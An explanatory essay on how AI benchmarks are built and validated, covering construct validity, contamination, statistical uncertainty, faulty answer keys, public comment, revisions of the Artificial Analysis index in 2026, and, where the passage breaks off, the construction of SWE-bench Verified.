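# How AI evaluation benchmarks are chosen and validated, and whether public comment makes them more valid

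## What a benchmark measures and how its validity is tested

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to track progress, and Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the tools for deciding whether a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. The people who write these tests mostly work in universities, AI companies and nonprofits, and they decide for themselves what to test and how to score it. One proposal is to let anyone comment on a draft benchmark before it is used, as regulators do with draft rules. Whether that would make the tests better depends on what "better" means, and people who study measurement use the fairly exact term "validity" for it.

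### From answers to a score

GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems, shows how the scoring works. A program sends the model one problem at a time, usually with instructions about the form of the answer. The program then extracts the final number from the model's reply and compares it with a stored answer key. The score is the share of problems for which the two numbers match. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3 percent used this kind of exact matching for at least part of the test. Some benchmarks have a second language model grade the replies (17.1 percent) or ask people to rate them (13.0 percent).

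An *item* is one question or task in a benchmark. The *harness* is the software around the model during the test, which supplies prompts, tools and memory, and changing it can change how models rank. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, run without worked examples in the prompt, and compares the rankings with those from HELM, an older collection of results whose prompts did contain examples. The rankings mostly agreed on ten benchmarks, with a mean rank correlation of 0.74 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation), but the correlation was 0.25 on four benchmarks where the model had to write out its answer in an exact format. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both collections.

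A benchmark's *construct* is the ability or property its makers want to measure. For GSM8K it is multi-step mathematical reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports how people interpret and use a score, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and doubtful for another. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they want more argument for treating the same score as a measure of logical reasoning.

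*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same score. In *New Report* (February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a group of models averaged roughly 83 percent on both a set of word problems about small tables and a set about logical fallacies, but their results on any single question varied less from run to run for the tables. Reliability does not guarantee validity. A spelling test may give very stable scores but be useless as a measure of arithmetic.

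An *item error* is a fault in an item, such as an answer key that gives 14 where the right answer is 15, or an automatic check that rejects a working program. *Contamination* is the presence of items or their answers in a model's training data. Models did markedly worse on new problems written in the style of GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. The usual defence is a *held-out set*, items that the makers keep private so that nobody can train a model on them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (October 2026), the data company Scale AI keeps the 600 questions of its chemistry benchmark DualChem private for this reason, having built the benchmark with the US government's centre for evaluating AI models. *Saturation* is the point at which the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates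 them. Desai and colleagues dropped four of their 56 benchmarks because the gap between the top model and the median one had almost disappeared.

### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence that a benchmark is valid can come from how well it covers the construct it is meant to measure, whether its scores agree with an outside criterion, how its scores relate to other scores, and whether its items are sound.

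A benchmark covers only a sample of the much larger set of possible items, and an unrepresentative sample supports a narrower claim than the benchmark's name suggests. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics contest taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how well it handles large numbers, which language models struggle with.

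An outside criterion is something people care about and can observe without the benchmark. For a set of medical exam questions, it might be whether doctors who use the model reach more correct diagnoses. Most users of a score would want this evidence, but it is expensive because someone has to collect the diagnoses.

Evidence from other measures takes less work to gather. If two tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other (convergent evidence). Scores on tests of different abilities should be less closely related (discriminant evidence). Soundness of the items is the most concrete of the four. Each question should have a defensible answer, the answer key should contain it, and the scoring program should accept it when a model gives it.

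A benchmark can pass on one count and fail on another. Five hundred flawless arithmetic questions are still a poor test of legal reasoning.

### What benchmark makers check

To find out how often benchmark makers supply any of this, Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, most of them from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. The team then used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to screen titles and abstracts, after checking its choices against human ones on 50 articles. This left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these, kept 445, and answered a fixed list of questions about each one's construct, tasks, scoring and claims.

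Most articles (78.2 percent) defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers classed 47.8 percent of those definitions as contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has several competing definitions or no clear one. Only 16.0 percent of articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4 percent offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. Another 12.3 percent took all their items from datasets that were readily available, and 27.0 percent took some of their items from such datasets.

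Comparison with outside criteria is the least documented kind of validity evidence. The review reports that 31.2 percent of benchmarks have some comparison to a realistic setting, but its appendix shows that this figure includes 119 cases in which the reviewers judged the benchmark realistic in itself. The benchmark's authors compared their results with results from a more realistic setting in only 23 cases.

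These percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 76 percent of the time. This much disagreement would not explain the large gaps (16 percent for statistics, 23 cases of outside comparison), but it could explain a difference of a few points. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

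From the findings Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations, each with a checklist:

1. Define the phenomenon, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, by testing side skills such as output formatting on their own.
3. Build a representative set of items by sampling from a defined space of tasks.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data, and compare scores on the new version with scores on the old.
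5. Prepare for contamination, with tests for it and a held-out set.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models, and justify the number of items.
7. Analyse the models' errors, to see whether they come from the construct or from something else.
8. Justify the claim to validity, from the definition through the task to the scoring.

GSM8K does well on several of these. Its problems were written from scratch and checked by people before release, and the GSM8K paper reports results over multiple runs. The paper includes no error analysis, and the benchmark has no held-out set. Because arithmetic slips can mask good reasoning, the paper's own model was given a calculator. The benchmark doesn't include one, so other people's scores depend partly on whether they add it.

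A benchmark's makers can do all eight steps alone, and the checklist doesn't require them to consult anyone. So anyone arguing for public comment has to show either that outsiders do some of these steps better than the makers, or that makers skip them unless someone is watching.

### Scores in relation to other scores

Desai and colleagues ran the largest recent test of convergent and discriminant evidence. They dropped the saturated and format-sensitive benchmarks and sorted the remaining 48 by construct (reasoning, knowledge, bias, refusal of harmful requests and so on). They then tested whether benchmarks with the same construct label rank models alike and whether those with different labels rank them differently.

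Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly with each other, and some correlations were near or below zero. Reasoning benchmarks and knowledge benchmarks correlated with each other about as strongly as benchmarks within each group did, so there is little sign that the two groups measure different things. In a subset of benchmarks covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format (such as multiple choice or free text graded by a language model) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared construct did.

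BBQ is a test of social bias, and it is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model. A typical question mentions that a man and a woman often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Across the 53 models, BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The difference in average correlation was 0.15, with a 95 percent interval from 0.07 to 0.23.

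Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations among safety tests may be weak because bias or refusal is several different things, each measured properly by a different benchmark. Correlations alone cannot show whether this is the reason or the benchmarks measure badly. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) attributes this difficulty to missing theory. A nomological network specifies how constructs should relate, for instance that reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with social intelligence. Without one, researchers don't know which correlations to expect, and averaging many benchmarks into one score does not help.

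Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis that appeared as a paper in February 2026, tries to turn these ideas into numbers. The starting point is the standard factor model from psychology:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores on several tests, f is a shorter list of underlying abilities, L is a table of weights showing how much each test draws on each ability, and e is the error specific to each test, such as error caused by confusing wording. It is convergent evidence if two maths tests both have a sizeable weight on the same ability, and discriminant evidence if a history test has a smaller weight on that ability.

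Unlike human test-takers, language models do better at nearly everything as they get bigger, so the strongest "ability" that the method finds may be little more than size. Kearns applied the method to the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of puzzles from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. A single factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation that the tests shared, and it rose with model size. The thesis therefore models ability (f) as a weight times the logarithm of the number of parameters, plus an error, and replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. No single factor dominated in the new statistical model. Two large factors accounted for 41 and 36 percent and looked roughly like simple parsing and semantic intuition. A third, at 14 percent, looked like multi-step tracking and drew on similar puzzles to a factor that had accounted for 16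 percent in the first statistical model.

Kearns attributes the loss of the dominant factor to the size term, but a version with the S-shaped curve and no size term divided the variation almost identically, at 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the curve seems to account for most of the change. To test the new method's usefulness, Kearns predicted scores on each of the 19 puzzle groups from the other 18. The method had a lower error than its main rival on 12 groups, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70 percent of the average advantage came from a single group.

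The thesis is more persuasive as a warning that, if size lifts all scores together, a correlation between two maths benchmarks is weak evidence that either one measures mathematics. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general factor from their comparisons. The weak correlations they found among safety tests are more striking because this factor would tend to raise them.

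### These items, or items like them

A score of 81 percent on a 500-item benchmark can measure how well the model does on those items or estimate how well it would do on the much larger set of items that the benchmark's makers could have written. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

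Suppose a model has probability pᵢ of answering item i correctly. Benchmark accuracy is the average of pᵢ over the n items in the test, and generalized accuracy is the expected value of pᵢ over the whole population of similar items. The best estimate of both may be the same 81 percent, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain. The estimate of benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the model's answers vary from run to run, and more runs reduce this uncertainty. The estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which items happened to be included in the test, and running the model more times doesn't remove that uncertainty.

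The usual formula for the standard error, the standard deviation of the item results divided by √n, suits generalized accuracy, which is how well a model does on the kind of question a test contains. It gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy, which is how well the model does on the test's own items. With 500 items and a score of 81 percent, the formula gives a margin of about 3.4 percentage points either way. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. On one of them, the graduate-level science test GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

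They recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical model that jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each item's difficulty. It gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions. The whole approach assumes that the items resemble a random draw from some population. Bean and colleagues found random sampling in 17.1 percent of benchmarks. For most of the rest, it is hard to say what population the items represent, and the interval does not account for that.

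### What fifty wrong keys do

Statistics of this kind also assume that the answer key is correct. In an invented example, a benchmark has 500 items, the key is wrong on 50 of them, and Model A is very slightly better than Model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the 450 sound items | 405 | 408 |
| Correct answers on the 50 items with wrong keys | 47 | 40 |
| True score | 452 (90.4%) | 448 (89.6%) |
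| Recorded score, if no wrong answer matches a wrong key | 405 (81.0%) | 408 (81.6%) |
| Recorded score, if B's wrong answers match 6 wrong keys | 405 (81.0%) | 414 (82.8%) |

A perfect model would score 90 percent on this benchmark, because it would answer all 500 items correctly but be marked wrong on the 50 with wrong keys. In general, if a share e of the items has wrong keys, the recorded score is (1 − e)s + em, where s is the model's accuracy on the items with correct keys and m is how often it gives the same wrong answer as the key on the rest. A model can score above 90 percent here only by matching some of the wrong keys, so a score of 93 percent would be a warning sign, most likely of contamination.

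The reversal can happen without cheating. Model A is slightly more accurate, but its advantage comes from items with wrong answer keys, where its correct answers earn no credit, so B scores higher. This is more plausible than it may seem, because people who write keys are more likely to make mistakes on hard items, where a better model has the largest advantage. If B also tends to make the same mistakes as the key-writers, its measured lead grows.

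Only correcting the keys restores A's lead, and that requires someone to solve the 50 items again. Deleting the items leaves B ahead, with 90.7 percent to A's 90.0 on the remaining 450. Repeating the runs narrows the intervals around 81.0 and 81.6, which makes the test more reliable but leaves the order wrong. Such errors matter little near the bottom of the scale, where models differ by tens of points, but they become important as a benchmark approaches saturation and the gap between the leading models becomes smaller than the share of bad items.

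Statistical tools can narrow the search for flawed items. The difficulty estimates in NIST's method pick out items that are oddly hard for strong models. *BenchMIRT* (September 2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, describes a method for auditing benchmarks prompt by prompt to find which capabilities they measure. An item flagged as oddly hard may still be sound, and difficulty estimates miss items where strong models give the same wrong answer as the key, because those items look easy. Someone who knows the subject has to check the items, and this is the most obvious way for outsiders to contribute.

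### How outsiders get in

Outsiders can take part before a benchmark exists, while it is a draft, or once people are using it. In *open submission*, anyone may offer items. A testing programme that NIST announced in July 2026 partly follows this approach. Researchers and domain experts may contribute datasets, and NIST runs leading models on them while keeping the data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. *Developer consultation* means asking for advice from the companies whose models will be tested, or giving them early access. These companies know best how a harness can cause a model to fail, but they also have the most to gain from a test that makes their models look good.

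*Third-party review* is a check of a benchmark by people who neither made it nor build the models it tests. *Public comment* is a set period in which anyone may submit written views on a published draft before it becomes final. NIST took public comment on its draft guidance on running benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Open error reporting* is a standing invitation to report faulty items in a benchmark already in use.

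MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium whose board mixes academics with large and small companies, combines several of these. It built its AILuminate safety benchmark in a working group that anyone could join and that settled design questions by consensus, although *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that most participants were researchers and engineers. The benchmark tests chatbots on over 24,000 prompts, some of them kept hidden, in twelve hazard categories. Its authors include staff of Google, Meta and NVIDIA, which make the kind of model it grades.

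These routes suit different faults. A chemist who reads a test question can spot a wrong answer key in minutes. A nurse who reads a draft definition of "medical competence" may notice that it leaves out talking to patients, which is a gap in coverage. Commenters can also propose a study of whether scores predict what happens in a hospital, but even expert comments cannot replace running it.

Public comment also conflicts with keeping test items secret, because people have to see an item to comment on it, and an item the public has seen can end up in training data. Developers of a held-out benchmark can publish their definitions, scoring rules and a few sample items for comment, and show the remaining items only to a few trusted reviewers. Public comment will then mostly address coverage and scoring, and wrong answer keys in the hidden items will go unnoticed unless the reviewers catch them.

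### Four grades of evidence that a process helped

Supporters of a consultation usually point to what changed afterwards. Those changes are some evidence that the measure is more valid, but not nearly enough to show it. Claims of improvement fall into four grades, from weakest to strongest.

1. The makers changed something in response. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, write that version 1.0 of AILuminate built on feedback on version 0.5. This shows that someone listened. The change may have made the measure better, worse or merely more acceptable to those who commented.

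2. Item errors fell. Here there is a count before and a count after, ideally by people who did not do the correcting. Fewer wrong keys mean a higher cap and less risk of a reversed ranking. Coverage may be as poor as before.

3. Scores predicted an outside criterion better. If the revised benchmark forecasts real performance more accurately than the old version did for the same models, the improvement reaches the thing people care about. It could still come from the extra time and money that went into the revision, whoever supplied the ideas.

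4. The measure beat a comparable one made without the process. Only a comparison of this kind separates the effect of consultation from the effect of simply working on the benchmark for longer.

A direct test of the fourth kind would take a lot of work. The makers would split a draft benchmark at random, publish one half for comment, and pay experts to revise the other half with the same budget and deadline. A panel that did not know which half was which would count the errors remaining in each. The makers would then check which half's scores better predicted how the models performed in actual use.

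## The Artificial Analysis index and developers' result tables: who decides which benchmarks count

Most people see benchmark scores in the results table a developer publishes with a new model, or in an outside index that combines several benchmarks into one number. Few read the papers that introduce the benchmarks. The developer or the index's publisher chooses which benchmarks to include, and a different choice can change which model ranks first.

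### Developers' tables

The summary on OpenAI's September 2026 release page for GPT-6 Astra lists three scores. Astra got 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath (research-level maths problems), 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle games) and 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. ARC-AGI-3's makers measured 62.7 percent for Astra with their standard harness. A more detailed passage on the page also reports 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, which is similar to ExploitBench. None of these four tests is in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted outside index.

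OpenAI's published results included some in which competitors did better. The software company Vellum reviewed every category OpenAI published and noted that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was slightly ahead on agentic coding, in which a model works with tools over many steps, and that a Claude model was ahead on the Artificial Analysis index.

There is a decent case for letting developers choose the benchmarks. They know what they built a model for, and a company that sells a coding assistant has little reason to report tests of unrelated skills such as poetry. They also know more than anyone else about the training data. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected its ExploitBench result, so it built a new version of the test covering June to August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff in April. Some tests are also hard for anyone else to run. For example,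 OpenAI ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym with Astra's production safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

But the developer also benefits from a good-looking table, and readers cannot see the tests that it ran and left out. It can also raise a score by choosing how to run a test. The founders of Artificial Analysis told the podcast Latent Space in January 2026 that this was one reason they run tests themselves. They gave the example of Google using an elaborate prompting method to put Gemini 1.0 Ultra ahead of GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. With the usual five worked examples in the prompt, Gemini scored 83.7 percent and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, according to Google's own figures.

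Outsiders can check a published score by running the test again. The research institute Epoch AI did this for GPQA, a graduate-level science test, using each developer's best model among those Epoch had tested itself. Epoch's scores had a standard error of about 2 to 3 percentage points, so at the 5 percent significance level it could only detect discrepancies of at least roughly 4 to 6 points. Rerunning a test does little about results that developers don't publish. Mistral had published no GPQA result for Mistral Large, so Epoch had to use a third party's figure that the company endorsed.

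The clearest evidence on omissions concerns tests of social impact. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 release reports from developers and 183 post-release evaluations. Developers reported little on bias or environmental impact, and reported less over time, while academics and nonprofits covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. In interviews, developers said they give such disclosures low priority unless they help sell the product or a regulator wants them. Because the study counts what developers published, it cannot distinguish tests a company never ran from tests it ran but did not report. It also provides little evidence about capability benchmarks, which developers have a strong incentive to report when the scores are good.

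Dropping a benchmark can be the right decision. OpenAI dropped the coding test SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because its own audit had found faulty items. But a reader who sees only the release table cannot tell whether a company dropped a test because it was faulty or because a rival now scores higher on it.

### How Artificial Analysis builds its index

An outside index lets someone who doesn't build the models choose which benchmarks count. Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron started Artificial Analysis in 2023, after Hill-Smith had trouble picking a model for a legal assistant he was building, according to AI Engineer's *Artificial Analysis*. The company runs every test itself. Cameron told Latent Space that, under what it calls its "mystery shopper" policy, it also opens accounts that developers cannot trace to it, so that nobody can serve it a better model than customers get.

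The index is a weighted average:

Index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is a model's score on each component, from 0 to 100, and w is the share of the total that Artificial Analysis gives to that component. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, from November 2026, which has nine benchmarks in four categories weighted at 25 percent each: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Version 5.0.2, which has since replaced it, also has nine. The methodology's four principles are that all models get the same conditions and prompts, that grading should not penalise a correct answer for its form, that prompts contain instructions but no worked examples, and that the company discloses its prompts and criteria.

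These principles govern how the tests are run but don't determine which tests belong in the index or how much each should count. The equal split between categories is a convention, and so is the formula that converts results on AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects, into a score out of 100. Judges compare two models' work at a time, and Artificial Analysis uses these comparisons to calculate an Elo rating, as in chess. It then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the whole index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that to 1.5 points.

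Artificial Analysis made two of the nine benchmarks, AA-Briefcase and the factual-knowledge test AA-Omniscience, which together carry 30 percent of the weight. Others come from companies with products in the area being tested. Zapier, a workflow automation company, made AutomationBench, and Cognition, which sells coding agents, made FrontierCode with the maintainers of open-source projects. Until October the index also included GDPval-AA, which uses office tasks from OpenAI, a company whose own models the index tests. In June GDPval-AA had the largest weight of any benchmark, at 20 percent. There is no obvious sign that supplying the tasks helped OpenAI. In the June figures, its GPT-5.5 had an Elo rating of 1531 on GDPval-AA, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 1818.

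OpenAI models also do much of the grading. Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies for AA-Briefcase, to reduce bias toward a judge's own model family. But AA-Omniscience, GDP.pdf, FrontierCode and HLE-Diamond, which together make up 45 percent of the index, each use an OpenAI model as their only language-model grader (FrontierCode also runs software tests). Artificial Analysis says it picked the grader for HLE-Diamond by checking candidates against human judgement. The best evidence on how much the grader matters is from August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders of three benchmarks and updated a fourth benchmark. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7.

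### What the 2026 revisions did to the scores

VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 of the index, released in January, removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, three tests that companies had long cited in their marketing. Version 5.0.1 includes none of version 4.0's ten benchmarks in the form it had in January. The table gives the weights, in percent, for three later versions.

| Benchmark | What the model does | 4.1.1 (August) | 4.3 (September) | 5.0.1 (November) |
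|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Office tasks from 44 occupations | 20 | 10 | – |
| AA-Briefcase | Multi-week business projects | – | 15 | 15 |
| 𝜏³-Banking | Bank customer support | 14 | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | – | 5 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench | Technical work at a command line | 16 (version 2.1) | 10 (version 4.0) | 10 (version 4.0) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | – | – | 15 |
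| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | – | – | 15 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 8 | 10 | – |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 6 | 10 | 10 (harder subset) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-written academic questions | 12 | 10 | 10 (HLE-Diamond) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 6 | – | – |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual questions | 8 | 10 | 10 |
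| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoiding invented answers | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| AA-LCR | Questions about long documents | 6 | 5 | – |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional PDFs | – | 10 | 5 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, which was current when OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Four days later, it scored 53 on version 4.3. Between the two versions, the index gained three benchmarks (AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf and AutomationBench-AA), lost two (GPQA Diamond and 𝜏³-Banking), and switched to a harder version of Terminal-Bench. The three new benchmarks and the harder Terminal-Bench made up 40 percent of the weight in version 4.3. Adding up the smaller of the two weights for each test that stayed gives 51 percent, so only about half of the index was the same in both versions.

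GDP.pdf alone explains a good part of the fall. Astra scored 33.2 percent on it in the September results from Artificial Analysis (2026). Even that was the highest score of any model, because an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion for its task. If GDP.pdf's 10 percent weight had gone to a test on which Astra scored 61, its old average, the index would have been 2.8 points higher. Version 5 halved the weight of GDP.pdf and changed much else, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* now gives the model 57. All three figures are for the same model at a high effort setting. At its lowest setting, it scores 43 on version 5.

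The revisions changed the order of the models as well as lowering their scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1, two points above Astra. On version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gives it 51, two points below Astra. Astra's lead over OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, grew from four points on version 4.2 to six on version 4.3. The new Terminal-Bench contributed 1.9 of those six points, because Astra scored 19.2 percentage points higher than Sol on it and it counts for a tenth of the total.

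A two-point difference is weak evidence. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks. If its score is an estimate of how well a model does on similar tasks, Astra's 59.1 percent has a margin of error of up to 12 points either way, which adds up to 1.2 points of uncertainty to the index from this component alone. The margin on the difference between two models is usually smaller, because both attempted the same tasks.

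The components of version 4.3 also show how freely a developer can choose the benchmarks in its release table. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on the index. Astra was ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (59.1 percent to 52.0), GDP.pdf (33.2 to 26.2) and the share of AutomationBench workflows completed in full (41.6 to 32.1). Fable 5.1 was ahead on AA-Briefcase and SciCode. OpenAI could publish a table of the first three benchmarks and Anthropic a table of the other two. The tables would have no rows in common, and each would accurately show its own developer's model ahead. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model designs, prints a model's scores in the index's four categories next to its total, so readers can at least see where its points come from.

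Scores from different versions can't be compared over time either. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 in January with 51, the same score that Claude Opus 5 had in September. The matching scores don't measure progress between those months, because the tests were harder by September. Artificial Analysis publishes all its current scores on the latest version, so comparing those scores avoids this problem.

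### Whether the changes were improvements

Artificial Analysis gives three reasons for the September revisions: more realistic tasks, less saturation and more private test sets. The case for reducing saturation is strong. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, because it no longer separated the leading models, and in September the company dropped GPQA Diamond for the same reason.

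Removing easy items has drawbacks, though. For version 5, Artificial Analysis cut the 30 of the revised CritPt's 70 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the remaining 40 would score 71 percent on the full set but 50 percent on the subset. The cut also slightly favours models outside the seven, because any failures they had on the 30 removed problems no longer count.

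Private tests have grown from about a fifth of the index's weight in June to 45 percent in version 4.3 and 60 percent in version 5.0.1. George Cameron told Latent Space that once everybody watches a test, developers can get better at it without making their models more capable in general. But outsiders can't check private items, and this index has had errors. During 2026 Artificial Analysis corrected answer keys in AA-LCR and faulty or ambiguous questions in AA-Omniscience. It also raised the time limit for SciCode from 60 to 300 seconds, because slow but correct programs had failed under the old limit. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now lists SciCode as under review. Benchmark makers also found some faults. Sierra fixed the grader for its 𝜏³-Banking benchmark, and the CritPt team supplied better grading in November, after which Artificial Analysis regraded every model. The September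 announcement doesn't give the number of wrong answer keys, so readers can't tell how much errors fell.

Realism is the hardest of the three claims to check. Multi-week business projects look more like paid work than multiple-choice science questions do, which is an argument about coverage. Showing that the new index is more valid would require comparing both versions with an outside measure, such as how much usable work companies get from each model. Such a comparison would also test Artificial Analysis's claim that its index is a more useful synthesis than any other metric.

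### Who gets a say

Artificial Analysis decides on the changes itself. It works with benchmark makers (Zapier let it run a private set of 657 tasks) and takes some settings from developers, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. None of its four announcements between June and September mentions a draft for public comment. The company also has commercial ties to the industry it measures, because it sells advice and custom benchmarking to customers that include technology providers. There is no evidence that these ties have affected the index. The untraceable accounts guard against special treatment during testing, but they have no bearing on which tests are chosen.

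The timing of the September changes shows why that choice matters. Artificial Analysis had held back updates to keep the index stable during several big launches, then released version 4.2 the day after Astra came out. It had been planning version 5 for months, so the new tests were probably not a reaction to any one model. But the company already had results for the leading models when it settled the weights, so it could see whom a change would help, and outsiders have to trust that this played no part. They would need less trust if the company published its rules for adding and dropping tests before applying them.

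Public comment would be easier to arrange for an index than for a benchmark, because the list of tests and their weights are already public and no secret items would leak. Users could point out that the index is mostly in English, or that coding, which makes up a quarter of the score, matters little to a hospital. The most motivated commenters would be the developers, who have reason to argue for tests that their own models win. The index's frequent changes would also make comment difficult. Version 4.2 lasted three days, and even a one-month comment period would have outlasted it, version 4.3 and most of the month's new models.

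### A fitted scale instead of an average

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, deals with part of the problem by statistical means. It has no hand-set weights. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which estimates one ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from all the available scores at once:

expected score = σ(a(C − D))

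C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 when ability equals difficulty.

Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, a hard one has difficulty 2, and a is 1 for both. A model with ability 1 should get about 73 percent on the easy test and 27 percent on the hard one. A plain average gives it 73 if it took only the easy test, 27 if it took only the hard one, and 50 if it took both. The fitted scale gives it an ability of 1 in all three cases, because it allows for the difficulty of each test. Replacing an easy benchmark with a hard one made every model look worse in September, but it need not do so on the fitted scale. Models that took different tests can also share a scale, as long as enough other models took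 both.

The choice of benchmarks still matters because the method assumes a single ability. If most of the benchmarks test maths and coding, C will mostly measure skill at maths and coding, and a model that is unusually good at law will get little credit for it. Kearns's work on the BIG-Bench Hard puzzles is a reason for caution about assuming a single ability, since one factor seemed to dominate in one statistical model but not in another. The method also treats contaminated scores like any others, so they raise the estimate.

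The method also treats a missing result as simply unknown. If a developer publishes results only for the tests on which its model did unexpectedly well, the model's estimated ability goes up. Tests that Epoch runs itself avoid this problem, but a developer's own result table does not.

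## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: checking by a developer and hired reviewers

OpenAI helped make SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark it dropped in February 2026. It hired 93 software developers to screen out faulty items from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, and in August 2024 it published 500 of the items that passed. OpenAI later audited some of those 500, which shows roughly how many faults the first check missed.

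### From a bug report to a test item

Many programmers keep their code on GitHub, a website where users can report a problem with a program (an *issue*) and propose a change that fixes it (a *pull request*). A pull request often includes tests, short programs that check whether the code now does what it should. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from 2,294 issues in 12 popular Python projects. Each item is an issue paired with its pull request.

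The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must edit the code without seeing the tests. The harness then runs one set of tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. It also runs a second set that already pass on the old code, to check that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test in both sets passes. In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the items.

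The project's own tests therefore serve as the answer key, although nobody wrote them for that purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored a setting called "copy". The maintainers decided to retire the setting. Their test checks for a warning whose exact wording they agreed on in a discussion the model never sees, so a model that only makes the setting work gets no credit.

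### How OpenAI chose the 500

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could act on their own, as part of its policy on dangerous capabilities. Faulty items made the models look weaker than they were, which is the wrong direction for a safety test to err in. OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's authors on the new version, in these steps:

1. OpenAI's engineers labelled 50 items themselves and used them to train and test candidate reviewers, all of whom had experience with Python.
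2. OpenAI drew 1,699 items at random from SWE-bench and gave each one to three reviewers, who worked separately.
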